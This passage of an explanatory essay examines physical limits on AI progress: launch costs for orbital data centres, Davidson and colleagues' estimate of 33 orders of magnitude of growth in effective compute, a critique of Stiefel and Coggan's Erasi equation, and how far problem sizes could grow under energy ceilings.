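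Launch cost is the bigger obstacle. SpaceX is aiming for satellites that provide 100 kilowatts per tonne. At that ratio, satellites providing a gigawatt would weigh 10,000 tonnes, about 24 times as much as the International Space Station. Launching them at around $3,000 a kilogram, roughly the list price on a Falcon 9 rocket, would cost $30 billion, as much as building and equipping a data centre on the ground. The main saving in running costs would be electricity, worth about $2.6 billion over five years at $60 per megawatt-hour. Google has estimated that launch prices might fall to $200 a kilogram by the mid-2030s. Launch would then cost $2 billion, roughly the same as the electricity saved, before counting the price of the satellites or of chips that nobody can repair. A company might still pay extra to avoid the wait for land and a grid connection.

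### An estimate of 33 orders of magnitude

In a February 2025 research note for the research group Forethought, Davidson and colleagues estimated how far AI could progress if only physical limits constrained it, measuring the room for growth in effective compute. They called the note rough and said they had less confidence than usual in its methods and conclusions.

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude |
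|---|---|
| Better software | about 13 |
| Chips approaching Landauer's limit | about 6 |
| More energy for chips on Earth | about 5 |
| Capturing all the Sun's energy | about 9 |
| Total | about 33 |

The figure for energy on Earth combines two possible increases. AI chips' share of the world's electricity, then 0.1% to 0.3%, might grow 100-fold, and solar power might let the economy capture 3,000 times as much energy as it does now. If the factor of 3,000 applies to electricity, the world would have about 10,000 TW, of which AI would use 1,000 to 3,000 TW. Generating that total would require panels with 20% efficiency over about half the planet, including the sea. If the factor applies to all human energy use, the total is about 62,000 TW. That is two-thirds of the sunlight that reaches the ground, and more than these panels could collect even if they covered the whole Earth. An increase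 of five orders of magnitude is therefore close to the most that the planet could physically supply. An increase of three and a half orders of magnitude is much easier to imagine, since covering 1% of the land with panels would provide about 55 TW, or 3,000 times what AI data centres used in 2025.

Capturing the Sun's whole output would take a swarm of collectors surrounding it. A swarm at the Earth's distance would use up about 85% of the mass of Mercury, even if its panels weighed only one kilogram per square metre. Light would take almost 17 minutes to cross it, so the swarm would suit separate jobs far better than a single calculation.

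These figures start from measured quantities. The software figure is the largest of the four and has the least evidence to support it. Davidson and colleagues assume that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 FLOP and that GPT-6 would take 10^29. If each operation is equally useful in both, GPT-6 learns 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, so software could improve by at least five orders of magnitude. They then add four to twelve more, because people spend little of their lives studying, often from poor material, and evolution probably didn't find the best way to learn. The total is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with 13 in the middle.

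The figure for GPT-6 came from assuming that training compute would grow as much between GPT-4 and GPT-6 as it had between GPT-2 and GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-6 in 2026, when the largest known data centre could have done only about 8 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. If the training run took 10^28 FLOP or less, the first gap shrinks from five orders of magnitude to four or fewer.

The estimate of human computation is even less certain. A lifetime total of 10^24 FLOP corresponds to about 10^15 operations a second for 30 years. According to aleph.se, one estimate based on the energy that nerve signals use gives 10^13 to 10^16 operations a second, while the median of a collection of published estimates is 10^18. Using the median would raise the lifetime total to 10^27 FLOP, only one order of magnitude below a 10^28-FLOP model. The meaning of "equally useful" is also unclear, because a model has learned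 the facts of many professions, while a person has learned those of one, along with physical skills such as walking.

The extra four to twelve orders of magnitude come from a paper that was still forthcoming. The ends of that range differ by a factor of 100 million, and taking the midpoint doesn't make the estimate better supported. The true figure could still be high, since Magic's roughly fiftyfold saving over a leading open model suggests that plenty of room for improvement remained in 2026. But if training efficiency keeps tripling every year, 13 orders of magnitude would take 27 years.

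Adding the rows also assumes that each gain keeps its full value when combined with the others. The combined gain could be larger than the sum if some methods work better at larger scale, or smaller if some exist only to save scarce compute.

### The Erasi equation

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, reach the opposite conclusion, that energy makes superintelligence highly unlikely with present kinds of computer. Their preprint proposes what they call the Erasi equation (for "energy requirement for artificial superintelligence"):

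energy use = power of a brain × f × G × s.

Here f is how many times more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same computation, which they put at 2.7 × 10^14, with a brain using 12 watts. G is the number of people whose combined thinking the AI must match. They use 8 million, assuming that 1% of humanity spends a tenth of its time planning and coordinating. The factor s is how far the AI must surpass those people, and they use 3 because a human brain is three times the size of a chimpanzee's. The result is 7.8 × 10^22 watts, about 450,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A more optimistic estimate, in which the AI has to surpass only one person and copies the brain's functions without simulating every detail, is about 10 TW, half of all human energy use.

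The estimate depends heavily on f, which comes from a simulation of mouse brain tissue by the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland. A supercomputer drawing 270 kilowatts took just over eight hours to simulate one second of activity in 10 million neurons. Eight hours is 28,800 seconds, so the simulation ran about 30,000 times slower than real time, but Stiefel and Coggan multiply by 300,000. With the correct slowdown, simulating the 100 billion neurons of a human brain in real time would require 7.8 × 10^13 watts, or 6.5 × 10^12 times the power of a brain. This ratio is about 40 times lower than the value of f that Stiefel and Coggan use. It reduces the optimistic case from 10 TW to about 0.23 TW, or roughly 7% of the world's electricity.

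The supercomputer was inefficient too. It performed about 5 billion FLOP per joule, while a B200 manages 2.3 trillion, admittedly with shorter numbers.

The premise matters more than the arithmetic. Stiefel and Coggan hold that an AI must perform as much computation as the brain does, down to the changing shapes of individual molecules, and they rule out clever shortcuts from the start. Better algorithms are such shortcuts. AlphaFold 2 predicts protein structures without simulating folding, and Stockfish plays chess without simulating a grandmaster. According to aleph.se, a computer can add a thousand numbers almost instantly, while a person would take an hour because human thought uses a great deal of neural machinery for each simple step. Even simulating neurons can take less computation, since a simplified model that reproduces their firing takes 13 operations per step and a more detailed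 one takes 1,200.

The post on aleph.se responds to an earlier version of the argument, in which the physicist Lawrence Krauss estimated that a computer equal to a human mind would need more than 10 TW. The post also makes the broader objection that assuming some number of operations for the brain and then calculating the energy "will give you any answer you want", which applies to both versions.

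Jacob Cannell estimates that a brain-sized AI would need about a kilowatt per copy on existing chips. With that input, eight million copies, tripled for superiority, would draw 24 gigawatts, which is only a little more than AI data centres averaged in 2025 and three trillion times less than Stiefel and Coggan's main answer. Cannell's figure could also be badly wrong, and 24 million copies of a person might not add up to a superintelligence. But a limit that changes by twelve orders of magnitude when one disputed assumption changes can't rule anything out. Existing models are also evidence against the limit. OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture when all the world's AI data centres together used a small fraction of the 10 TW that the optimistic case requires for one mind.

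### The ceiling in problem sizes

Without software and space, Davidson and colleagues' figures allow about 11.5 orders of magnitude more computation than today (38 doublings), if the chip figure is taken as 6.5 before rounding. Adding the Sun's whole output raises the total to 20.5 orders of magnitude (68 doublings).

| How the work grows | Gain from chips and the Earth's energy | Gain with the Sun's whole output |
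|---|---|---|
| n^2 | 560,000 times the size | 18 billion times |
| n^3 | 6,800 times | 6.8 million times |
| 1.1^n | 278 more units | 495 more units |
| 2^n | 38 more units | 68 more units |

All the AI chips now running could perform about 2^101 operations in a year at peak speed. In that time they could solve a problem that takes 2^n steps up to about n = 101. With nearly perfect chips, the limit would be 139 if solar panels covered half the planet and 169 if the chips used the Sun's entire output. An algorithm that needed only 1.5^n steps would let today's chips reach n = 172.

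Language models are somewhere in between. Under a scaling law with an exponent of 0.15, 11.5 orders of magnitude more compute would shrink the gap between a model's loss and the lowest loss it could reach by a factor of about 53. Nobody knows what a model that close to the minimum could do, or where the text to train it would come from.

If intelligence is an n-squared problem, as Naam supposed, each doubling of it takes four times the computation. Chips and the Earth's energy would then allow 19 doublings, and the Sun's energy would allow 34. Gwern thought a few dozen would be plenty, and even 19 would multiply intelligence by about 500,000. If the computation required instead doubles with each added unit of intelligence, the same resources would not allow even one doubling beyond what today's fleet can reach.
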